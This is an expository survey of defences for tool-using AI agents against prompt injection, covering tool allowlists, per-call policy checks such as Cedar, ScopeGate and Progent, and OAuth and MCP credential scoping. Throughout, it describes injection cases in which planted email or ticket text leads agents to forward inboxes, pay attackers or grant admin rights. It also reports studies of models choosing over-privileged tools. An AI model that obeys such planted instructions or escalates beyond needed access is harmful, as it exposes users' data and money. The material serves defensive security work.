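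In OWASP's example, a personal assistant summarises incoming email, but the developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send messages, and a malicious email gets the assistant to forward sensitive contents of the inbox. OWASP suggests using a tool that can only read mail, using an access token with read-only scope, or having a person press "send" on every draft. Each of these stops the assistant from sending email on its own, but may not close every other route, because Willison also counts loading an image from a web address, or showing the user a link to click, as ways to send data out.

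In the ServiceNow test, the protected text moved from one ticket to another without leaving the company's system, and the attacker read it there with an ordinary login. A reviewer who counted only email and web requests would have concluded that the agents had no way to send data out. For this purpose, "externally" has to include any place that someone without a right to the data can read.

Willison's condition is about data theft, but an injected instruction can also do a great deal of harm without sending data anywhere. It can make an agent delete a customer's records or pay a false invoice. When Costello's agent made the malicious user an administrator, no data left the system at that moment, but the user could then log in and read whatever they liked. Closing every outgoing channel stops an injected instruction from sending out a company's secrets, but the company may still lose records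 or money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea to cover some of these harms. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes deletions, payments and new roles. Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Costello's pair of agents had all three. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not expect the rule to prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes or the harm from excessive privileges.

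The rule permits an agent to read untrusted text and change things as long as it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Willison points out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that this combination can still do harm. For instance, an agent that reads public comments and edits a company's public help pages could publish false instructions without touching anything confidential. Meta could reply that the help pages are a sensitive system, but then the rule's protection depends on the developer having thought of them as one before the attack.

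## Limiting which tools the model is offered

Willison advises blocking the model from sending data out, which often means removing a tool. Removing a tool reduces what the assistant can do without changing the credentials.

The application has to enforce the list as well as show it to the model. A model can output the name of a tool that nobody described to it, by guessing or by copying the name from planted text. If the application would still run that tool, leaving it out of the descriptions makes the call less likely but not impossible.

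In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write that an agent typically has access to every tool, "whether necessary for the current task or not". They quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors that the current task needs, and describe this as least privilege enforced by hand. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), only 8 of the 35 developers in the study described limiting which tools their agents could access and how the agents could use them. The number of tools is also growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

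### Lists by application, role and task

The simplest list is fixed for the whole application. The developer sets it in the configuration and needs to know only what the assistant is for. GitHub's MCP server offers tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default, and an operator can add other groups or enable everything with the keyword "all". GitHub (2025) also shows a configuration with just two named tools, one for reading files and one for reading issues. With only these, a model could not use the server to create a pull request, which is how private code could leak in Willison's example. But a fixed list has to include every tool that any user might need for any task.

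A list filtered by role can be shorter. The filter runs after login and needs the role and the tools that role may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* puts the filter in a proxy between the agent and the tool servers. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", each agent presents a signed token stating its role, and a policy file matches roles to tags. The proxy returns only the matching tools when the agent requests a list, and checks again when the agent calls one. That role is the agent's, so an assistant that presents the same token for every employee gets the same tools for all of them. To filter by employee, the application has to put the employee's role in the token.

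Some products filter by the access token's scopes instead. According to Okta's *Scope-based tool loading*, Okta's server reads the scopes at start-up and removes any tool that requires a missing one. It also returns an error if the model tries an action without the right scope. GitHub (2026) describes similar filtering for its classic personal access tokens. Filtering saves the model from attempting calls that would fail, but it hardly changes what the assistant can do, because the credential would have blocked those calls anyway. According to Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, GitHub's server carries on without filtering if it can't fetch the token's scopes. GitHub can tolerate this because the credential still limits the calls, but a proxy that used one powerful credential for everyone could not safely do the same.

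A list chosen for each task can be shorter still, but the code can't draw it up until the user's message arrives. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a gateway classifies the request and derives a policy for the session. A request for a summary might expose only tools that read or transform text. The policy can remove tools from the application's fixed list but never add any, so misclassifying a request can't give the model more tools than the developer allowed. *ClawGuard* (2026) has a language model write the list from the system prompt and the user's task, before any outside text can influence the choice. AgentDojo also includes a filter of this type, but researchers dispute its score.

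Suppose the support desk has eight tools: search tickets, read a ticket, edit a ticket, delete a ticket, email a customer, refund an order, change user accounts and export the customer database. The table shows which of them the model might be able to use when a support agent asks for a summary of recent tickets.

| List | When the filter runs | What it needs to know | Tools offered |
|---|---|---|---|
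| None | Never | Nothing | All 8 |
| Fixed for the application | At start-up | The assistant's purpose | 6, without account changes and export |
| Filtered by role | After login | The user's role and its permitted tools | 5, with deletion also removed |
| Chosen per task | After the user's message, before the model reads a ticket | What the request requires | 2, search and read |

The per-task list is the hardest to get right. Christodorescu and colleagues compare AI agents with phone apps, whose developers can set permissions in advance because each app has a fixed purpose. An AI agent's purpose can change with the user's next sentence. If the support agent reads the summary and then asks the assistant to email one of the customers, the assistant needs the email tool again, but any instruction planted in the tickets is still in the conversation. Clearing the conversation first would be safer,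 but the assistant would lose what it had learned.

A list of allowed tools can also be too short. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and inspect several files, and an initial plan can easily omit one of these steps. The paper's system lets an isolated model review requests for missing permissions. This lets the agent finish more tasks, but the decision again depends partly on a model's judgement.

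### Hiding forbidden tools from the model

*Prompts Don't Protect* tested whether models avoid forbidden tools they can see. It used a registry of 507 tools based on services such as Stripe and Slack, and 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was forbidden. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue an urgent refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

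| Model | All tools visible | All visible, permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The first two columns probably exaggerate the danger, because the test forced the models to call a tool on every task. A separate run let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. When only the prompt restricted its tool use, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, though it also succeeded on fewer than 20% of legitimate requests. All three are small models that newer ones have overtaken, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a current assistant would behave.

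Any model would have zero errors here, because the study counts an error when the model selects a tool from the forbidden group, and the proxy removes that group and refuses calls to it. Persuading the model cannot change the result as long as the proxy works.

But the zeros don't cover what the model does with its permitted tools. In the run where models could decline, Llama still called a permitted tool for 71% of the requests that none of its tools could satisfy. A stray query by an analytics agent may be harmless, but a payments agent is permitted to use the refund tool, so if an injected instruction got it to refund the wrong person, the study's measure would not count that as an error.

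The proxy adds about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list. On legitimate tasks, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% compared with showing every tool, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%, even though the proxy never blocked a permitted call. The proxy does not protect against an agent that passes work to another agent with broader permissions, as ServiceNow's summariser did.

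### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Even without an attacker, a model may use a more powerful tool than it needs. If it is offered both a form for editing one record and direct access to the database, it may write to the database when the form would have been enough.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call works. A choice counts as over-privileged if the model uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones.

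Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool failed in 13 more, and after two failed in another 35.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After Ministral-8B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, since the requests in these scenarios are harmless and give the model nothing to refuse.

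Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt telling the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. It helped, but less once tools began to fail. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios and found that the original measure does not count cases where the model tries each ordinary tool once and then escalates, even though a retry would have worked. Qwen3-8B often did this when given the prompt. Its rate on the original measure fell from 56.6% to 29.8%, but the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point barely changed, from 70.4% to 71.7%.

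A low rate of over-privileged choices can also mean that the model stopped before finishing the task. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such choices in 1.5% of scenarios but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually stopped and reported the errors, which many administrators would prefer to a forced database edit.

Training aimed at this behaviour was more effective. Yang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalise early escalation. The rate fell to 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, with little loss of general ability.

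Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler measure, labeling each tool with how much privilege it carried. This lowered the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed the escalation. Combining the labels with the least-privilege prompt worked better. For the best-performing model, the combination raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still leaves almost half the tasks, so a developer who knows that the ordinary tools are sufficient should leave the powerful ones off the list, although some work will then have to wait when an ordinary tool is down.

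### Showing risky tools only when the task reaches them

Some tasks require a powerful tool, but only near the end. An agent replying to an email eventually needs the sending tool, but not while it searches the inbox. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) therefore recalculate the list of offered tools at every step.

Their method needs a description of each tool's inputs, results and risk level, and of any facts that must be established before the model may see it. Code then looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal with the lowest score:

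score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky action. The model is offered the next tool in the sequence only if the tool is low-risk or the required facts have been established. The model is never offered the sending tool when the user wants a summary of an email, but is offered it for a reply once the recipient has been confirmed, for example from the verified details of the original message.

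Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this with a simulated agent that follows an injected instruction whenever the tool it requires is visible to the agent. The attack success rate therefore depends only on which tools are visible.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number of risky tools visible | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| All whose inputs are available | 1.51 | 75% |
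| Next on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| Next on the path, with risk and authorisation checks (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks. The tool the attacker wanted evidently also looked relevant to the task, so it stayed on the list, and removing the others did little to improve safety.

Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they have not yet tried the method on an independent test such as AgentDojo. The method fails if planted text can forge the required facts, and attack success returned to 25% when they allowed this. Confirmation must therefore come from the user or a trusted system, not from the body of an email.

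### One email tool for every recipient

Once the model is offered the sending tool, the tool list can't control where the email goes. In the reply example, reading the message can both unlock the sending tool and bring a stranger's text into the conversation. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop bad arguments to an authorised tool.

Li and colleagues describe the same problem with payments. A check on the tool's name still lets a payment through if planted text gets the agent to pay a bill to the wrong account. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), redesigning a medical reporting application reduced the success of two types of attack but did nothing against manipulation of diagnoses through data fields. An agent that writes medical reports has to read the patient's data, so removing tools offers little protection against false entries.

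The support assistant has the same difficulty when an employee asks it to email customers who are waiting for refunds. Without an email tool it can't do the job, but a general email tool lets it write to anyone. A tool that emails only the customer who opened the ticket would work here, but employees may also need the assistant to write to colleagues, suppliers and couriers, each under different conditions. The developer can keep one email tool and have code check the recipient on every call, instead of building a separate tool for each case.

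## Checking every tool call outside the model

A per-call check is ordinary code outside the model that tests each tool call, including its arguments, before the call runs. It lets the support assistant keep its general email tool even though most addresses are off limits.

### What the check needs to know

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the check as a function. In simplified form:

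check(tool call, agent's identity and limits, policy) → allow, deny or escalate

"Escalate" means a person decides. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has the same three outcomes but also lets the decision depend on the current state of the run. For a chat assistant, the check ideally uses four facts: the user's identity, the task they set, the tool the model requests, and the arguments for that tool. Only the tool name and arguments should come from the model. The application already has the user's identity from the login and the task from the user's message.

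AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule in Cedar, a language for access rules. The rule lets only the user John process refunds, and only below $500. The username comes from John's login token and the amount from the model's call. If an injected instruction makes the model request a $5,000 refund, the check will block it, as it would any request for that amount. A $400 refund requested the same way in John's session will go through.

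Cedar denies a call unless a rule permits it, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. After a denial, the application can return an error to the model, which may then try a permitted call or tell the user why it stopped. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the company's gateway also omits from the tool list any tool that the rules would always deny.

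### Why the decision belongs in ordinary code

A developer could instead use a second model to judge each call. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) reports that coding agents such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code combine coarse permission rules with judgements of this kind. The developer doesn't have to list every legitimate request, but the second model can give different verdicts on nearly identical tasks, and planted text can steer it too. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to return a $1,500 overpayment to Bob. Her transaction history contains a note from an attacker, Eve, that asks for the money in Alice's name.

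Injected text can't persuade ordinary code, but a rule that permits payments in general treats Bob and Eve alike unless someone has listed the legitimate recipients. Ma and colleagues therefore have a model answer five fixed questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments, and use fixed rules to turn the answers into a decision. A missing or invalid answer blocks the call. Two of the questions depend only on the user's request, so planted text cannot influence their answers. The model answering the other three also receives earlier tool results, so an attacker could still try to mislead it.

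In tests on AgentDojo and an extension of it, this system executed no malicious calls, and its decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model judging directly. The tests used five standard attack templates, none adapted to the defence.

Code is a poor safeguard if it allows whatever its author failed to anticipate. Anthropic documents an example script for Claude Code that runs only when the model requests a file-deletion command and blocks one well-known form of mass deletion. The script is a sensible guard against accidents, but every command it doesn't list still runs. A check that denies by default blocks the cases its author forgot, so an oversight leads to a user complaint instead of a loss.

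The wording of a rule also matters. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS* that when the fact a rule depends on is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. Suppose the support desk's records lack an order date. A rule that forbids refunds after 90 days would not apply, so the refund would go ahead, whereas a rule that requires an order date within the last 90 days would stop it. Uchibeke extends the principle to the check itself, which must deny every call if the policy service is down.

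### What three common frameworks leave to the developer

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit from June 2026, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents. All three limit which tools exist, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a call are permitted.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, has a list of permitted actions and works with a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model specifies.

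The audit demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed call, of the kind a steered model might make, to change a merchant's payout account to an unknown one. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. The audit does not call this a software flaw, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the developer. It did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may check more than the public code does.

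The audit's own remedy, ScopeGate, puts each call through five stages:

1. **Tool.** The operator's policy must list the tool. (The paper calls this stage "scope", but it has nothing to do with the scopes on access tokens.)
2. **Values.** Restricted arguments, such as a payout account, must match a list of approved values.
3. **Money.** A payment must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
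4. **Repeats.** Where a repeated action would do harm, the application must supply an identifying key, so that a retry doesn't pay twice.
5. **Default.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every stage, and denies it if the check itself hits an error.

A check can easily fail open, as an early version of the money stage did. It refused any amount above the ceiling, but a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number" (NaN) passed, because NaN is never greater than anything. The current version accepts only amounts within the permitted range, so it refuses NaN.

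ScopeGate stopped every unauthorised call in its tests, but the tests were small. None of 48 prepared bypass attempts succeeded. In a 40-round adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied all of them. A payment agent running on Latam-GPT, a version of Llama 3.1, attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials and failed each time. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

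Uchibeke, whose company develops a similar check, ran a larger test with a $5,000 bounty for talking an agent into forbidden actions. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The model was presumably just as easy to persuade under either policy, but the restrictive one did not permit the actions the attackers wanted. The check typically took 53 milliseconds.

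Fixed lists work well for a merchant with one payout account, but less well for a support assistant, because it writes to different people every day and the right recipient depends on what the employee has just asked for.

### Rules written for each task

In Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new policy for each request. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on its arguments such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a text pattern. As in Cedar, prohibitions override permissions, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule. A company can add its own fixed rules, and the policy for a request cannot allow a call that they forbid.

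The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any outside text. The agent often learns things later that the policy should reflect, so the model also proposes updates as tool results arrive. Updating the policy is the risky step because those results may contain injected instructions.

Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows, and A(P′) is the set that the proposed policy allows, then:

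narrowing: A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

expansion: any other change

A logic solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes nine permissions and adds only one.

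In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The agent has no description of those tasks until it opens the email.

| Policy | What the agent has just learned | What it may now do | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Search for emails with that sender and subject | A model writes it from the request |
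| P2 | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also read 20 recent emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages | Expansion, so it needs approval |
| P3 | The user's Slack name is "alice" | The same, but send Slack messages only to alice | Narrowing, so it is automatic |
| P4 | One recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | The same as P3 | No change |
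| P5 | Progent has blocked an attempt to send that email | The same as P4 | No change |

P4 stays the same as P3 if the model that writes the updates ignores the planted instruction. If the model follows the instruction and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver finds that P3 allowed no such call, and the approver can refuse the change. In either case, the agent tries to forward the inbox, gets an error, and goes on to post the summary to alice.

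The solver cannot distinguish a good expansion from a bad one, because P2 and the attacker's change would both add permissions in response to the contents of an email. The approver has to recognise that the user wanted the listed tasks done but did not want the inbox forwarded. This is easy here but may be harder in a long task with unfamiliar tools.

### What Progent's results measure

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another test suite, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed close to the undefended agent's on both. GPT-4o served as the agent and wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user.

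With that setting, the solver could not have blocked anything, because the system accepted updates that expanded the policy as well as those that narrowed it. The fall to 1.0% therefore came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote and the code that enforced them. Even the initial policy, with no updates, lowered the rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings.

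Human review brought the rate to 0%. That is a best case, because the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow money transfers to just anyone or approve a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval, probably in part because the agent could use non-sensitive reading tools from the start on AgentDojo.

Progent was tested on models that newer ones have since overtaken. The main tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and others used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent itself resisted more attacks, there were fewer left for Progent to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

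Yu and colleagues, who built a competing system, reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a newer open model, Gemma 4 26B. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but utility without an attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the sixteen attacks that still worked, nine involved a request to pay a bill "like last month", three involved a bill stored in a file, and four involved refunds to someone in the transaction history.

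None of those requests names the recipient's account, so a policy written from the request has no account number to check against, and the attacker's number passes. The rival check, NOMOS, allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of the legitimate bill in the file, because the bill's account appeared nowhere else.

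### Whether planted text can loosen the policy

Villa, Kohno and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Progent in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026). That version already used two prompts to update the policy. With one, the model decided whether the policy needed to change, without seeing the tool's result. With the other, it wrote the change. They argued that a malicious result could still lead the model to relax the policy when writing the change, and recommended that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each update.

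The current version keeps both prompts and adds the solver. This partly answers the criticism, because planted text may still produce a looser proposal, but that proposal can't take effect without approval. The critics suggested using a separate model, but planted text could fool that model too, while the solver's comparison doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. If the company has switched on automatic approval, or the approver clicks through every request, a looser proposal can still take effect.

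Shi and colleagues tested that weak point using three kinds of adaptive attack, with automatic approval on. Attack success rose only slightly, evidently because GPT-4o wrote reasonable updates most of the time. The solver did not contribute to that, and the result may not hold for another model or a more patient attacker.

### A plan that tool results cannot change

A designer can remove this weakness by never updating the policy. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a model write a plan once per task. The model receives the user's request, the system prompt and the full list of tools, but nothing the agent reads later.

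The plan is an intent graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that show which steps must come first. Each step lists the tools it may use and can restrict an argument if the request determines its value, such as a named recipient. For every call, code checks that the plan includes the tool, that the earlier steps are complete, and that the arguments meet the restrictions. Writing the plan takes about 3.6 seconds, and checking a call takes about six millionths of a second.

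In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes an instruction to email an outsider, which an undefended agent followed. The graph allows the lookups but blocks the email.

Shavit tested the method by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table covers 76 tasks. A flagged task is a legitimate one in which at least one call failed a check. A blocked task had a call outside the plan or out of order, which is more serious than an unexpected argument. The "harmful step" column excludes malicious calls that only read the user's own data.

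| Checks applied | Attack success | Attack success at the harmful step | Legitimate tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Planned tools only | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| All checks, including order | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, own-data lookups exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

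The full set of checks would have interrupted about 31 of the 76 legitimate tasks, far too many for an assistant that people use all day. In at least 15% of tasks, the plan omitted a tool that the agent needed. The rules about order had the worst tradeoff, since they reduced attack success by about two percentage points and nearly doubled the share of blocked tasks.

Exempting lookups was a better tradeoff. Shavit sorted the 69 tools by hand and exempted the 44 that only read the user's own mail, calendar or similar data. The share of tasks blocked fell to 8.8%, and attack success at the harmful step stayed at 4.3%. The tool that fetches web pages still needed checking, because it can send data out.

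A second model then reviewed the calls that remained flagged. It received the request, the plan and the calls made so far, but no tool results. In a test of the lookup-exempt design on one set of plans, the reviewer reduced the share of flagged tasks from 27.6% to 21.1% and released none of 226 flagged harmful calls. An attacker might still influence the reviewer through a call's arguments, and Shavit did not test such attacks.

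A replay can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. The agent might find another route to the attacker's goal, in which case the true attack success rate would be higher than measured, or another way to finish the user's task, in which case the checks would cause fewer tasks to fail. Shavit tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but the undefended agent followed none of 20 planted instructions, so the checks had nothing to prevent. The measured benefit therefore applies to agents as easily steered as GPT-4o. Twenty runs with one familiar attack are weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would fare against a persistent attacker.

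### Who writes the policy

Researchers disagree about whether a model should ever write the rules. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* forbids it at every stage, even for a draft prepared long before the agent runs, because a model that planted text can steer should not decide what is permitted. This argument is strong for rules written during a task, but weaker when a model translates a company's own policy document before any outsider's text is involved. The main danger then is ordinary translation errors, which are common.

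*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model on 372 written access requirements. Asked directly, the model produced fully correct rules for fewer than one in six. Most often it produced no usable rules, which an administrator would at least notice. Eight of the requirements for which it did produce rules called for prohibitions, and it wrote a complete set for only three of those.

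Yu and colleagues had a model turn customer-service policies into rules, then used ordinary code to look for rules that could not work. They found 29 among 79 draft rules for an airline (37%) and 7 among 53 for a retailer (13%). One retail rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. A more capable model made some of the same mistakes.

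Code that compares rules with tool descriptions can find that kind of deadlock, but not a rule that can be followed but misstates the policy. A telecom company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

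AWS also lets a model draft rules from plain language. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) says that security and compliance staff can write rules without changing the agent's code. Mathematical analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, can never apply, or conflict. It also compares versions of a policy, much as Progent's solver does. In AWS's example, a rule refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition that the order must also exceed 200 units. This loosens the rule, although it looks stricter, because an order for 73 units that was previously refused the discount would now get it.

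This analysis cannot check whether a rule matches what the company meant. In the refund example in AWS's documentation, the written requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so John can't refund exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but a valid rule with a mistaken limit of $5,000 would also pass the analysis.

### Calls that are hard to check

Rules about tools and arguments work best when each tool does one thing. Some agents do everything through a single command-line tool that accepts almost any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in this arrangement. A rule that names only the tool would treat reading a file, installing a package and contacting an outside server the same way, so a per-call check would have to interpret the command itself.

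A check also has no effect on calls that don't pass through it. AWS's rules cover only traffic sent through its gateway. Progent can run as a proxy in front of a finished product without changes to the product's code, but the proxy doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. If a call reaches the mail server or payment system by another route, only the credential it carries can limit what it does.

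## Narrow credentials and permissions granted by the user

A mail server checks the credential on every call, so a narrow credential limits what an injected instruction can do even in a badly built application. In many products, the user decides how narrow to make it by approving a consent screen once and then answering permission prompts while the agent works.

### From the consent screen to the token

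ChatGPT and Claude both use OAuth to connect to outside services. When an employee connects an assistant to a Google account, for example, the assistant's application opens Google's login page in the browser. The employee signs in there, so the application never receives the password. Google then shows the employee which permissions, called scopes, the application has requested. If the employee agrees, Google issues an access token, which the application attaches to each request.

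Each scope permits certain methods, the individual operations a service offers to outside programs, such as listing messages or deleting one. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 79 methods and ten scopes in Gmail, and 247 methods and 84 scopes in Slack. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that a scope restricts the application but does not define the user's own rights. The service therefore still has to check those rights on each request.

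Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond OAuth* that the service cannot distinguish one permitted use of a token from another.

Suppose a company has 500 mailboxes, and an employee asks the assistant to find a courier's message and put the delivery date in the calendar. The table shows what an injected instruction in that message could make the assistant do with each of three credentials, if its tools can make every call the credential permits.

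| Credential | Mailboxes within reach | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service credential with full mail rights | 500 | Read, send and delete mail |
| The employee's full token | 1 | Read, send and delete mail, change the calendar |
| Token narrowed to the task | 1 | Read mail, add calendar events |

Switching from the shared credential to the employee's token protects the other 499 people. Narrowing that token also partly protects the employee, but the assistant can still read the whole mailbox. If its permission to add events includes inviting guests, it can send what it has read to an outsider in an invitation.

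Developers do not always give agents narrow credentials. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes a person is present, whereas agents often act long after the person has left and call several services in one task. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged end up either replaying the user's own token or giving the agent a broad, permanent key.

### The rules for MCP servers

Many assistants now reach mail, files and databases through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, so the protocol's rules affect how narrow the assistants' tokens are. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (July 2026) makes authorisation optional. Its OAuth rules apply to servers reached over the web, while a server that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the local environment.

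An MCP server often sits between the assistant and another service, such as a mail provider. The simplest way to build one is to forward the assistant's token to the mail provider, which is called token passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this. The server must accept only tokens issued for it, and it needs a separate token, issued by the mail provider, to call that provider.

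Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives three reasons why a server should not accept and forward tokens that were not issued for it. If a server accepts any valid token, a thief who steals one from a weak service can use it at a stronger one. The mail provider may also assume that the server has already checked a forwarded token, which makes the server a confused deputy. Finally, the mail provider's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program.

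The ban does little against an injected instruction, which works without a stolen token. The assistant presents the right token to the right server, and the server makes the call with its own token for the mail provider. How much damage the instruction can do depends on the scopes of both tokens.

An assistant normally learns which scopes to request when a server refuses its first call. The refusal can name the scope needed, such as permission to read files, and the assistant should then request only that scope. If the refusal names none, the assistant should request every scope in the server's published list. Model Context Protocol defends this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose assistant lacks the information about each service to choose, so the user can decide on the consent screen. This is reasonable if the published list is short, as the specification intends. But the same guidance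 describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and if a server does this, an assistant using the fallback will request all of them at once.

Permissions can also grow during use. If a token lacks a scope needed for a later call, the server refuses the call and identifies the missing scope. The assistant should then request that scope together with all those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks may run for a long time, and that agents may need more privileges as they learn more. If an assistant requested only the new scope, it might gain permission to write files but lose permission to read them. The drawback is that a scope the user granted for one unusual task stays in later requests unless someone removes it.

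Products do not always support these gradual requests. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the coding program Cursor reported having to log out completely and repeat the consent process to add a scope. This is a single complaint, but anyone who has gone through this has a good reason to grant everything the first time.

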